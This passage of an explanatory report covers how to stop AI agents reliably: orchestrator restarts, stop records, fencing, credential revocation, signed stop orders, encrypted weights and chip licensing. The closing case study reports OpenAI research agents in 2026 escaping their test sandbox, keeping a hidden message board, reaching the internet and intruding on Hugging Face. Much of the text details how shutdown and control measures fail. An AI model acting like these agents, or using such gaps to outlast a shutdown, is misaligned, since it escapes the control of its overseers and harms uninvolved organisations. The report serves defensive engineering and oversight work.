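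Kubernetes runs programs in units called Pods, each on a single node. The administrator usually writes a Deployment, which describes the program and the number of copies. The Deployment manages a ReplicaSet, which maintains that number. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet*, a ReplicaSet identifies its Pods by their labels and creates new ones from a template when there are too few. It replaces a Pod lost for any reason.

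Setting a copy aside for investigation also triggers a replacement. Staff can take a Pod out of a ReplicaSet by changing its labels, for example to examine what the program has in memory. The ReplicaSet then counts five Pods instead of six and starts another, so seven copies are running. Deleting the ReplicaSet doesn't help while a Deployment manages it, because the Deployment creates another ReplicaSet. Deleting the Deployment normally removes the Pods too, but one option leaves them running as orphans, and a later ReplicaSet that looks for the same labels will adopt them.

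Switching off the orchestrator is also a mistake. When Kubernetes' central interface fails, most applications keep working but nobody can change anything in the cluster, according to Prometheus Operator's *Kube API Down*, a guide for on-call engineers. Staff would lose their usual way of stopping the copies, while the kubelet (the Kubernetes program on each node) could still restart any that crashed.

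### The same shutdown in two orders

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent runs on Kubernetes as six Pods on three nodes. The queue holds 25 waiting tasks, and the agent is working on six more. An administrator begins with the copies she can see:

- **14:00.** She deletes the six Pods. The ReplicaSet creates six replacements. The old copies never confirmed that they had finished their six tasks, so the queue hands those out again.
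- **14:03.** She sets the target to zero. Five of the replacements exit. The sixth is on a node that has lost contact with the orchestrator, and its status stays at "Terminating".
- **14:10.** She forces Kubernetes to delete the sixth Pod's record. The list of Pods is now empty, but the sixth copy is still running.
- **14:30.** A colleague releases a small correction to the agent's configuration. The stored file still asks for six copies, so Kubernetes starts six.

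Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* warns that applying a stored file resets the number of copies to the number in the file. The page discusses this as a conflict between the file and an autoscaler, but applying the file after a shutdown can also start the copies again.

A safer order has five steps:

1. Change the target. The administrator removes any autoscaler and sets the number of copies to zero, both in the running cluster and in the stored file. Kubernetes then begins to end the copies without replacing them.
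2. Block new starts. She suspends scheduled jobs, pauses automatic releases and sets a quota of zero Pods for the agent's part of the cluster.
3. Drain the queues. She stops the programs that add tasks and moves the waiting tasks to a holding queue that no copy reads.
4. Kill what is left. She ends any copy that has not exited and cuts the power to nodes that don't respond.
5. Check. She looks for surviving copies on the nodes as well as in the orchestrator's list, then checks the queue again for tasks that have returned.

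The quota in step 2 cannot replace step 1. A ReplicaSet with a target of six Pods keeps trying to create them while the quota is in place, and it succeeds as soon as someone lifts the quota.

Even in an emergency, there is little reason to kill the copies first, because setting the target number of copies to zero takes one command and also ends them. Isolating a node's network first can be justified, but the target still has to change soon afterwards. Once Kubernetes starts to evict the unreachable node's programs, the ReplicaSet creates replacements on other nodes.

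### Autoscalers

An autoscaler changes the target by itself. The standard one in Kubernetes runs every 15 seconds by default and calculates

new number of copies = current number × measured load / desired load

rounded up. This can defeat an attempt to throttle a system. Suppose the wholesaler cuts the agent from six copies to two, and the desired load is 60% of each copy's processor allowance. The two remaining copies run at 100%, so the autoscaler asks for 2 × 100 / 60 = 3.3, or four copies. If those also run at 100%, it next asks for seven, one more than before the cut.

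Kubernetes makes an exception for zero. If someone sets the target number of copies to zero and the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, Kubernetes stops adjusting the number until someone changes it again. Yet in *How do I stop a service with HPA enabled in production?*, DuploCloud warns its customers that setting zero may not work, because the autoscaler can bring the service back, and advises removing the autoscaler first. Both accounts may be right, since other software often manages Kubernetes' settings. In a case described in GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero*, a management program restored its expected number of copies after someone had manually set zero. GitLab's developers changed the program to leave such zeros alone.

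As of Kubernetes 1.37, the autoscaler can reduce a program to zero copies to save money on idle graphics processors, then restart it when, for example, tasks arrive in a queue (Kubernetes, 2026). A count of zero can therefore mean either an automatic reduction or a manual pause. To distinguish the two, the autoscaler records a condition called ScaledToZero when it makes the reduction itself. If that condition is absent, it treats the zero as a manual pause and does not restart the program.

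This feature can mislead an administrator who drains the queue first, because she sees nothing running while the autoscaler can still start new copies. With no tasks waiting, the autoscaler removes the last copy after a default delay of five minutes and records that it did so. Setting the target to zero by hand then has no effect, because it is already zero. If the autoscaler is set to run one copy per 30 waiting tasks, the next task to arrive starts a copy. Removing the autoscaler prevents this. Alauda's *Pausing Autoscaling in KEDA* describes how KEDA, an add-on autoscaler, can also hold a program at a chosen number of copies, but anyone who can edit its settings can release the hold.

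### Scheduled jobs, queues and stored copies

According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, suspending a scheduled job does not stop runs that have already started. Starts that fall due during the suspension count as missed, and unless the job has a starting deadline, Kubernetes schedules them as soon as someone lifts the suspension. An administrator who lifts it while tidying up days after an incident could therefore start an AI job. A starting deadline of 200 seconds prevents an hourly job from catching up unless someone lifts the suspension within 200 seconds after a scheduled start. Kubernetes also does not start a job that has missed more than 100 starts, but an hourly job takes over four days to miss that many.

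Many queues hide a task while a program works on it and redeliver it if no confirmation arrives in time. This protects work from crashes, but killing the purchasing agent also returns its six unfinished tasks to a queue that staff have just emptied. Staff should check the queue again after the longest redelivery delay. If that delay is 30 minutes, a check after five minutes could miss tasks that have yet to return.

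A Kubernetes Job is designed to run until its work is finished, so if someone deletes a training Pod, the controller may create another, which can load the latest checkpoint and continue. Kubernetes' *KEP-2232* introduced a way to suspend a Job, which deletes its active Pods and prevents new ones until someone resumes it. Staff should also remove the job's permission to read its checkpoints, in case someone submits it again under another name.

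Backups may hold the old target number of copies as well as the weights. If the wholesaler restores its cluster settings after an unrelated disk failure, the restored Deployment may again specify six. Stored program files can also allow a restart. The example in Kubernetes' scheduling documentation uses a setting called IfNotPresent, which lets a node start a program from its own cached copy, so deleting the program from the central store does not prevent a start on a node that has used it before. Cached weights present the same problem, although encryption can make them useless to anyone without the key.

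### Nodes that come back online

When someone deletes a Pod, Kubernetes normally waits for the Pod's node to confirm. A 2017 Red Hat bug discussion lists the steps: Kubernetes marks the Pod for deletion, the kubelet cleans it up on the node and sends a final request, and the Pod's record disappears only after that request. If the node is unreachable, the final request never comes.

The blog post *Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (gangmuk, 2025) describes trying to delete a Pod that served Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The delete command hung because Kubernetes could not confirm that the Pod had stopped, so gangmuk had to force the deletion. That removed the Pod from the list but did not show whether the model was still running.

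Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* lists three ways such a record can disappear: someone or something deletes the node's own record, someone force-deletes the Pod, or the node responds again and its kubelet kills the Pod. Only the last shows that the program has ended. In a shutdown, staff should therefore leave the Pod's record in place until they have inspected the node or cut its power.

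When a node comes back online, it usually kills any Pod that someone deleted while the node was offline. Static Pods, which a kubelet starts from files on its own node, are an exception. iximiuz Labs' *CKA Practice*, a training exercise, explains that the kubelet can run them without the central interface and that their entries in the central list are read-only copies. To stop a static Pod for good, staff have to remove its file from the node. The documentation for Omnia, a tool for setting up computing clusters, adds that Kubernetes may still list static Pods as running after their node has shut down, and that they restart when the power returns. If a node was offline during a shutdown, staff should erase it before starting it or start it on an isolated network.

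### Tombstones

Databases have a similar problem with deleted data. Apache Cassandra stores copies of each item on several nodes, and a node that is offline during a deletion keeps its copy. When it returns, a routine repair compares the nodes and may conclude that the others have lost an item. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* shows the effect with an item A on three nodes, one of them offline:

| Method of deletion | Two working nodes | Offline node | All three after repair |
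|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the item | Nothing | A | A |
| Add a tombstone | A, marked as deleted | A | A, marked as deleted |

Cassandra uses the second method. It writes a tombstone with a time stamp, and queries ignore any older version of the item. By default it keeps tombstones for ten days, after which routine clean-up may erase them and the deleted data to save disk space. If a node returns on the eleventh day, the other two may have no record that A ever existed. Cassandra then treats A as new data and copies it back to them, creating what its documentation calls a zombie.

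IBM reproduced the fault on three nodes by shortening the retention period to five seconds. Engineers stopped one node, deleted a record on the other two, waited for the tombstone to expire and restarted the stopped node. Each query read from two nodes, and the deleted record came back when one of them was the restarted node. Two of the three possible pairs include that node, so if the database chose each pair equally often, two-thirds of queries would return the record.

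To prevent this, DataStax's *How is data deleted?* recommends repairing a node when it recovers and repairing every table within each retention period. O'Reilly's *Delete operations* advises replacing a node that has been unavailable for longer than the retention period.

An operator's stop records need stricter retention rules than Cassandra's tombstones. They must outlast the longest absence of anything that could restart the system. If the wholesaler keeps backups for 90 days, a stop record that expires after ten days cannot prevent a restart when someone restores a backup on day 60. Stop records are few and small enough to keep indefinitely. Ten thousand of them at one kilobyte each take up 10 megabytes.

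Cassandra also lets a later update overwrite a tombstone. This is sensible when a customer deletes an address and then enters it again, but it is dangerous for a stop record. A job that registers itself again a second after the stop would cancel the stop, and a job on a node with a fast clock might too. Only an authorized restart should override a stop record, regardless of timestamps.

Every program that can start the system has to read the record first, and must not start the system if it can't read the record. The record also has to cover replacements for anything staff deleted, since someone or something may rebuild it, as happened with a message board at OpenAI in July 2026.

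### Fencing with rising numbers

A tombstone prevents a new start, but a node that was frozen during the shutdown may resume in the middle of an action, even if its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) points out that checking the lease just before the action doesn't prevent this, since the node can freeze between the check and the action. He notes that some software has paused for several minutes, and that network equipment at GitHub once delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

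His remedy is to give each authorization a higher number than the last. In his example, a program gets permission number 33 to change a file, then freezes, and its permission expires. A second program receives number 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes and sends its change with number 33, the storage service refuses it because it has already accepted a 34. The etcd project, which makes the database where Kubernetes keeps its records, publishes a demonstration in which the storage program rejects a late request for the same reason.

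In a shutdown there is no second program, so nobody writes with number 34, and a service that only remembers the highest number it has seen would still accept 33. The operator therefore has to send the new minimum to the services. Suppose one of the wholesaler's nodes holds number 33 and is about to order a $4,000 payment:

- **14:00:00.** The node confirms that its permission is current, then freezes.
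- **14:00:30.** The operator stops the system and sets the minimum at the payment gateway to 34.
- **14:02:00.** The node wakes and sends the payment with number 33. The gateway refuses it.

If the payment gateway missed the update to its minimum number, it will still accept a payment from an old node. The update has to reach every service, just as a stop order has to reach every node, but a company may have a dozen services rather than thousands of nodes. Each service has to keep its minimum in permanent storage, or a restart could reset it. When someone authorizes the system to run again, its new copies receive number 35, and the services still refuse any old node that restarts later.

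Random values can replace the numbers if a service accepts only the current value, but antirez notes in *The Redlock Algorithm* that they have no order. With rising numbers, a service that missed the change to 34 can reject both 33 and 34 once it receives the new minimum of 35.

The system that receives a request has to check its fencing number. Outside companies such as the wholesaler's bank are unlikely to do this, so the wholesaler needs its own gateway in front of them and must prevent the agent from bypassing that gateway. The service that issues the numbers should also sign them, because Kleppmann's scheme is designed for programs that are late, and a malicious program could claim a number it was never issued.

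### Why a revoked credential may still work

Many systems issue temporary credentials that remain valid until they expire. On Amazon's cloud, they last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke them after they are issued. But the cloud checks a credential's permissions at each use, so the operator can remove them all, although the change may take a few minutes. A storage area may also have its own access rules, in which the operator must deny access separately.

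Amazon's documentation calls one version of this "revoking" sessions. Clicking a button adds a rule that denies every session begun before the click, but not those begun afterwards, as Kai explains on Amazon's security blog. The rule depends on when credentials were issued. Long-term keys have no issue time, so AWS warns that the rule does not affect requests signed with them. If an administrator clicks the button at 14:00, an agent with a long-term key that can open sessions can open a new one at 14:01 and carry on.

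If staff delete a key from the agent's vault, a copy on another machine still works. To revoke the key, they have to disable it at the service that accepts it. They also have to search the logs for any accounts or keys that the agent created while it had access.

The most serious case is a stolen signing key. If services check only a token's signature, anyone with the key can create new tokens with any name and expiry date, so revoking individual tokens doesn't help. Every service has to stop trusting the old key, which also invalidates the tokens of legitimate programs.

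Rotation (replacing credentials with new ones) should start with those that can create or restore others:

| Step | What the operator does | What can go wrong if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denies all access to the agent's identities | The agent keeps working during the remaining steps |
| 2 | Disables administrative credentials the agent could have reached | The agent restores its own permissions |
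| 3 | Replaces exposed signing keys and removes the old ones from every service | Someone makes new tokens |
| 4 | Disables long-term keys and the tokens used for automatic renewal | The agent's software opens new sessions |
| 5 | Denies all sessions issued before the end of step 4 | Sessions opened during the rotation survive |
| 6 | Issues new credentials to sound systems | Those systems stay offline longer than necessary |

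If the operator skips step 1, cuts off existing sessions at 14:00 and disables the long-term keys at 14:20, a session that the agent opened at 14:19 can last until 02:19 the next morning. Staff also need to keep the new credentials out of any vault the agent can still read, or the agent will obtain them as soon as they are stored.

Some of this work has to happen before an incident. AWS's *Revoke user access* assumes that a rule denying all access is already in place, and recommends automating the whole procedure. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone currently using the role and can destroy unsaved work. Replacing a signing key may also log out the responders, so they need an emergency account that does not depend on that key.

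## Making the ability to run depend on keys and licences

An operator who has blocked automatic restarts still has to guard against people who could undo a shutdown with a convincing start order or take down a healthy service with a convincing stop order. Cryptographic keys can protect both kinds of order. They can also lock the weights, or even the chips, so that they can't be used without current permission.

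### Signed orders

A digital signature protects an order from forgery. The issuer uses a private key to sign the exact text of the order, and every node holds the matching public key, which it uses to check the signature against the text. If an attacker changes "stop job 12" to "stop job 13", the check fails. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time, so a node can accept a signed order even over a channel that an attacker controls. The attacker can still block the order, which is one reason to use leases as well.

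A signature doesn't show whether an order is current. Suppose the wholesaler signs order 41 on Monday to start its purchasing agent and order 42 on Tuesday to stop it. Anyone who recorded Monday's order can send it again on Wednesday with its genuine signature, which is called a replay attack. Nodes can prevent this by accepting only orders numbered higher than the last one they accepted, as in fencing. A node that has accepted order 42 would then refuse order 41.

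A new node, or one restored from an old backup, may have no record of either order and could accept the replay. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes two remedies for a similar problem in AI chips. The chip can keep its count in memory made of fuses, which it can burn but not restore, so the count can only rise. Or it can include random data in a request for permission and accept only a signed reply to that request, so a recorded reply won't work. The wholesaler's nodes could use the second method by sending fresh random data with a request for the latest order before they start anything.

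An attacker can try to cancel a stop by issuing a new restart order with a higher number. If one key can sign both kinds of order, stealing that key is enough. Stopping and restarting therefore need separate keys, and each node has to check which orders a key may sign as well as whether the signature is valid. Nodes should also refuse orders numbered far above the last one they accepted. Otherwise someone with a stolen stop key could sign a stop with the highest possible number, leaving no higher number for a restart.

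Signatures would also let a company check that a stop order under the AI Kill Switch Act is genuine. The Department of Homeland Security could publish a public key and sign each order with the matching private key.

### One to stop, four to restart

Suppose five people each hold a key. Any one of them can stop the system, but four must sign a restart. There is a 2% chance that an attacker has compromised any given key and a 10% chance that any given keyholder is unreachable when needed. For now, assume that all these events are independent.

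A wrongful stop is possible if the attacker has at least one key:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

A wrongful restart requires at least four keys:

5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.00000079

That is less than one in a million. A legitimate restart is available if at least four keyholders are reachable:

5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 91.9%

The operator could also choose other numbers of signatures:

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker has enough keys | Chance that enough keyholders are reachable |
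|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.0078% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.000079% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00000032% | 59.0% |

Requiring one signature to stop makes sense if a needless stop does little harm. If people depend heavily on the service, the operator might require two, which cuts the risk of a wrongful stop from 9.6% to 0.38% but makes every stop wait for a second person. Requiring all five to approve a restart would make a wrongful restart extremely unlikely, but 41% of legitimate restarts would have to wait for someone.

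After a wrongful stop, staff need to find and cancel the compromised key before they restart the system, or the attacker can immediately stop it again.

The low risk of a wrongful restart depends almost entirely on the risks to each key being independent. If all five keyholders use the same model of security device, one flaw could expose all their keys. If this has a 0.1% chance of happening, on top of the separate risks, the chance that a wrongful restart is possible rises to about 0.1%, more than a thousand times the earlier figure. Adding more keyholders with the same device would barely reduce it. The chance of a wrongful stop rises only from 9.6% to 9.7%. In the extreme case, where the attacker always gets either all five keys or none, both chances are 2%.

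Keyholders should therefore use different devices, work in different places and report to different managers. Working in different places also helps with availability, because a power cut could make everyone in one building unreachable. Even then, all five signatures go through the same checking software. An attacker who can replace the list of public keys that the software trusts doesn't need any of the keyholders.

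### Encrypted weights

A machine that ignores stop orders can still be useless to an attacker if it has only an encrypted copy of the weights. The operator stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service. A node starts the model in four steps:

1. The node sends the key service a hardware attestation.
2. The key service checks that the hardware and software are on its approved list and that no stop order is in force.
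3. The service sends the key in a form that only the node's protected hardware can open.
4. The node decrypts the weights into protected memory and starts the model.

Parts of this are already in use. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

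To prevent a restart, the operator sets the key service to reject key requests. A contractor with a leftover password could still download the wholesaler's weights, but couldn't use them on an unapproved machine. As with deleting the weights, the operator still has to shut down instances that are already running separately.

The operator can also destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy permanently unreadable, including backups in distant vaults and stolen files that nobody can find. Erasing the copies themselves would require finding each one, whereas the operator only has to erase a key that is typically 32 bytes long. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try every key of that length.

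Destroying the key does not affect copies that are already decrypted. An engineer may have saved one for a test, and models derived from the original may be stored under other keys. The key may also have a backup. Destroying a key is irreversible, so an operator who may need the model again, or as evidence, should disable the key instead. The AI Kill Switch Act would also rule out destroying the only key to the weights after an emergency order, because it would require the weights to be preserved.

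The operator can split the key among the five keyholders so that any four can rebuild it. The usual method, secret sharing, makes the key one point on a curve that any four points determine, and gives each keyholder a different point. Three points fit every possible key equally well, so three keyholders together learn nothing about it. The quorum then no longer depends on software that counts signatures. If no whole copy of the key exists, any two keyholders can also destroy it by erasing their shares, because only three shares are left. Shares can also be lost by accident. If each has a 2% chance of being lost, there is a 0.38% chance that at least two will be, in which case the model is lost too.

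When four keyholders rebuild the key, the whole key exists on the machine that combines the shares, so that machine needs as much protection as the key service.

### Chips that need a licence

Someone who has the decrypted weights still needs chips to run them. Several proposals would therefore make AI chips stop working unless their owners keep renewing a licence. The licence would apply to the chip regardless of which model it runs.

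The 2024 CNAS proposal would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware (built-in software) and other software were valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need its own current operating licence, issued by the manufacturer or a regulator. The report says some commercial products already use hardware licences, and estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the protection secure enough.

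Petrie designed a simpler version, called offline licensing, that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can send the regulator a list of chip numbers, even by email, and load the licences the regulator sends back. The process has three stages.

To issue a licence, the regulator checks the owner and signs a small file for each chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.65 billion cycles a second would use up in almost exactly seven days.

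When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any the chip has used, grants a reasonable allowance and has a valid signature from the regulator. It then permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. If it finds no valid licence, it does not compute.

The licence meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. In the basic design, switching the chip off also forfeits the rest of the current licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder option in which a chip whose licence has expired keeps working at reduced capacity.

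The design needs firmware that owners can't replace with a modified or older version. Nvidia's public documentation suggests its H100 chip has this protection, but doesn't say how much secure memory is free for recording licences. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, and a more robust version about six months.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could in principle stop one kind of job on an AI chip and let the others continue, whereas a simple licence can only allow or stop everything on the chip, including harmless work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents them in a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that would hold the AI chip and a small supervisor processor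 that watches every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could limit how much computing a job uses, or prove to an outsider, without revealing the work itself, that the owner had kept to a rule.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cover modules built into new chips, modules added to existing chips, and encrypted connections between the chips in a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the modules conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in the meantime.

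### Why a fleet takes a week to stop

Licences are too slow to serve as an emergency stop. Suppose 10,000 chips have seven-day licences whose expiry times are spread evenly over the week. If the regulator stops issuing licences on Monday at noon, about 60 chips stop each hour, and the last ones run until the following Monday. If each chip also has one spare licence, none stop in the first week.

| Days after the regulator stops issuing | Chips running, no spare licences | Chips running, one spare each |
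|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8,571 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 5,714 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 5,714 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |

Without spares, the chips run for another 3.5 days on average, or 840,000 hours in total, compared with a total of 146 hours for the 10,000 nodes with 60-second leases in the earlier example.

The effect on an AI system depends on how it uses the chips. A training job across the whole fleet would lose a chip about once a minute from the start and couldn't make much progress without constant rearrangement. Inference would continue with shrinking capacity. If an instance needs eight chips with unrelated expiry times, the chance that all eight are still running after a day is only 29% ((6/7)⁸). But the owner can combine the remaining chips into new instances, which would keep most of the service going that day.

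If every licence expired at the same moment, say each Sunday at midnight, the whole fleet would stop together. But a shutdown order given on Monday morning would take almost a week to have effect, and a fault in the licence service on a Sunday night could stop every chip.

Shorter licences would shut systems down sooner, but they would also use up the fuse memory that Petrie suggests for recording licences more securely. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, weekly licences can continue for nearly two years, but hourly licences for only about four days. The chip could avoid this limit by requesting fresh permission for each new allowance, but then the owner would have to contact the regulator much more often.

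Owners who suspect a shutdown is coming could also save up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could issue more licences only after a chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones.

### The dispute over licensed chips

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of these proposals discuss, has rejected hardware kill switches. Its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and notes that they are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company called such controls permanent flaws and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors."

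The proposals differ from the control Nvidia described in that post, which could remotely disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent. With offline licensing, the owner knows about the licence and when it will run out, and nobody can send the chip a command to stop. CNAS argues that licensing requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and would apply it mainly to data-centre chips, which would leave out most medical scanners. Petrie notes that Nvidia itself limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, which he thinks was probably harder than licensing because the chip had to recognize the type of work.

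Nvidia is right that a licensing system would attract attackers. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licences for smuggled chips. To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests having a group of regulators and requiring signatures from perhaps two-thirds of them. With nine regulators and six required signatures, an attacker would need six keys to forge a licence, but could stop all renewals by keeping any four regulators from signing. The requirement therefore protects better against forged licences than against a wrongful shutdown. Spare licences would give the regulators time to recover from an attack that blocked renewals, but they would also let a dangerous system run longer.

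A government that controlled licence renewals could also use them to coerce another country, for example by threatening to shut down its data centres during a trade dispute. This concern affects sales even without a licence scheme. Shortly before Nvidia published its post, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips, Tom's Hardware reports. Requiring several countries to agree would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, if no country had a veto. It would also slow down an emergency refusal, and it wouldn't help a country that distrusted all the signatories.

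Licensing is harder to add to chips that customers already own. Petrie thinks an update could add it to chips with the right security features, if the law required it or if owners needed it to keep their warranty or buy more chips easily. Smugglers would have no reason to install the update. Chips without licensing would matter less as the total stock grew. If the stock doubled every year and every new chip required a licence, unlicensed chips would fall from all of the stock to half after one year and an eighth after three, so licensing would be little help in an emergency during the first year.

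The other weakness is tampering, because the owner has the chip and can work on it for as long as necessary. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only design is vulnerable to physical attacks but thinks they may require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. If a technician needed one day to defeat the licence check on each chip, 10,000 chips would take that technician 40 working years.

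CNAS recommends first making tampering detectable by inspectors, then working towards chips that resist it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, each of which would check for permission separately. An attacker would then have no single part to disable, but the design would take longer to deploy than a firmware update. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even imperfect protection can reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. This is a good argument for licensing as an export control, but a weaker one for licensing as a means of shutdown, because the few chips on which the protection fails may be enough to run a dangerous model.

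### Products and laws by December 2026

Nvidia now sells hardware that can help stop an agent, but it doesn't license chips. In September 2026 it announced Sentry, which Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes as a watchdog that runs on separate hardware, the BlueField-4 data processing unit. In Nvidia's design, this unit sits on the node's only path to the model. NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry inspects traffic between the agent and the model, examines the memory where the agent runs and enforces the operator's access rules. It also keeps records that reveal tampering. Nvidia says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds.

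Sentry runs outside the agent's machine, so an agent that takes over the machine's software can't simply switch Sentry off. For the same reason, an operator could use similar hardware to check signed stop orders. But Sentry requires supported equipment and protects only the nodes where an operator has installed it. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls it a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

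Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software began as an optional tool that could locate chips but not disable them, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026 the company said AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software checks where each chip is and whether it is genuine, so that export officials can audit it. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips.

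Location checks don't have to rely on the owner's account of where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A regulator could make such a check a condition of renewing a licence, but the check alone doesn't stop the chip from running.

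The main bill on the subject, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), also deals with location. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance the bill in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A revised text from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would give the department a year to issue its final rule.

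The measure was close to becoming law in early December. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass. The bill was set to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

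The provision closest to licensing in the 2025 text would give the Commerce Department a year to study further security measures, including ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally. The department would then have two years to require any measures it judged appropriate. If the final law kept that timetable and took effect in December 2026, a requirement to disable smuggled chips might not apply until December 2029.

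## A worked case: OpenAI's shutdown of its research agents in July 2026

OpenAI tried twice in July 2026 to stop research agents that were misusing its systems. After the first attempt, agents were back on the internet within two days. In the second, staff took ten days to find and shut down the last known copy of the models involved. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the times of many of the steps to the minute, so readers can check them against the four tests for "stopped".

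The agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking test in isolated containers. The server they used as a message board was Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own research network. In May, agents had begun to leave notes there and to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled the first incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the intrusion that followed the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish on their own.

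### The first attempt

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory. Staff who were restoring it the next day found an administrator account and scripts that agents had installed, and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Before bringing a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on 6 July, they removed the password that many research jobs shared and closed the known route to administrator rights.

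OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and by 16:01 they had a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, lists the rebuild under 8 July. The technical report's timestamp is more precise and fits better with the restart on 7 July.

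Staff had treated the incident as a compromised server and rebuilt it, which cleared the old message board only as a side effect. Agents then made a new board with a different feature of the same software. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board and the internet route were available, and wiping the server did not change what they had learned.

The agents also had the same reason to look for help. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the Hugging Face incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

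(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

By restarting the evaluation, staff gave a very persistent model the same unsolved tasks and another package store.

The first attempt probably did not pass even the first test, that nothing is executing. OpenAI does not say when the evaluations stopped before they resumed on 7 July. At 12:56 on 6 July, the rebuilt store received three requests for outside addresses, all of which failed. OpenAI has not identified the sender, which may have been a training job, but something was still running and trying to reach outside addresses during the supposed halt.

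It is also unclear whether the shutdown met the second test, that no earlier instruction is still taking effect. In May, agents in an unrelated training run set up relay programs on Hugging Face's servers, using credentials that other people had exposed. OpenAI has not said whether anyone removed these programs. Rebuilding the store and revoking OpenAI's own credentials would not have affected them.

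OpenAI's staff restarted the evaluations, not an orchestrator or timer. They presumably had the authority to do so, which satisfies the fourth test. But an authorized restart can undo a shutdown as thoroughly as an unauthorized one if the people who approve it don't know what the system was doing. Before a restart is approved, someone should have to explain the earlier behaviour and show that the agents can no longer repeat it. Here, the explanation could have started with the three failed requests.

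### Hugging Face cuts off the agents

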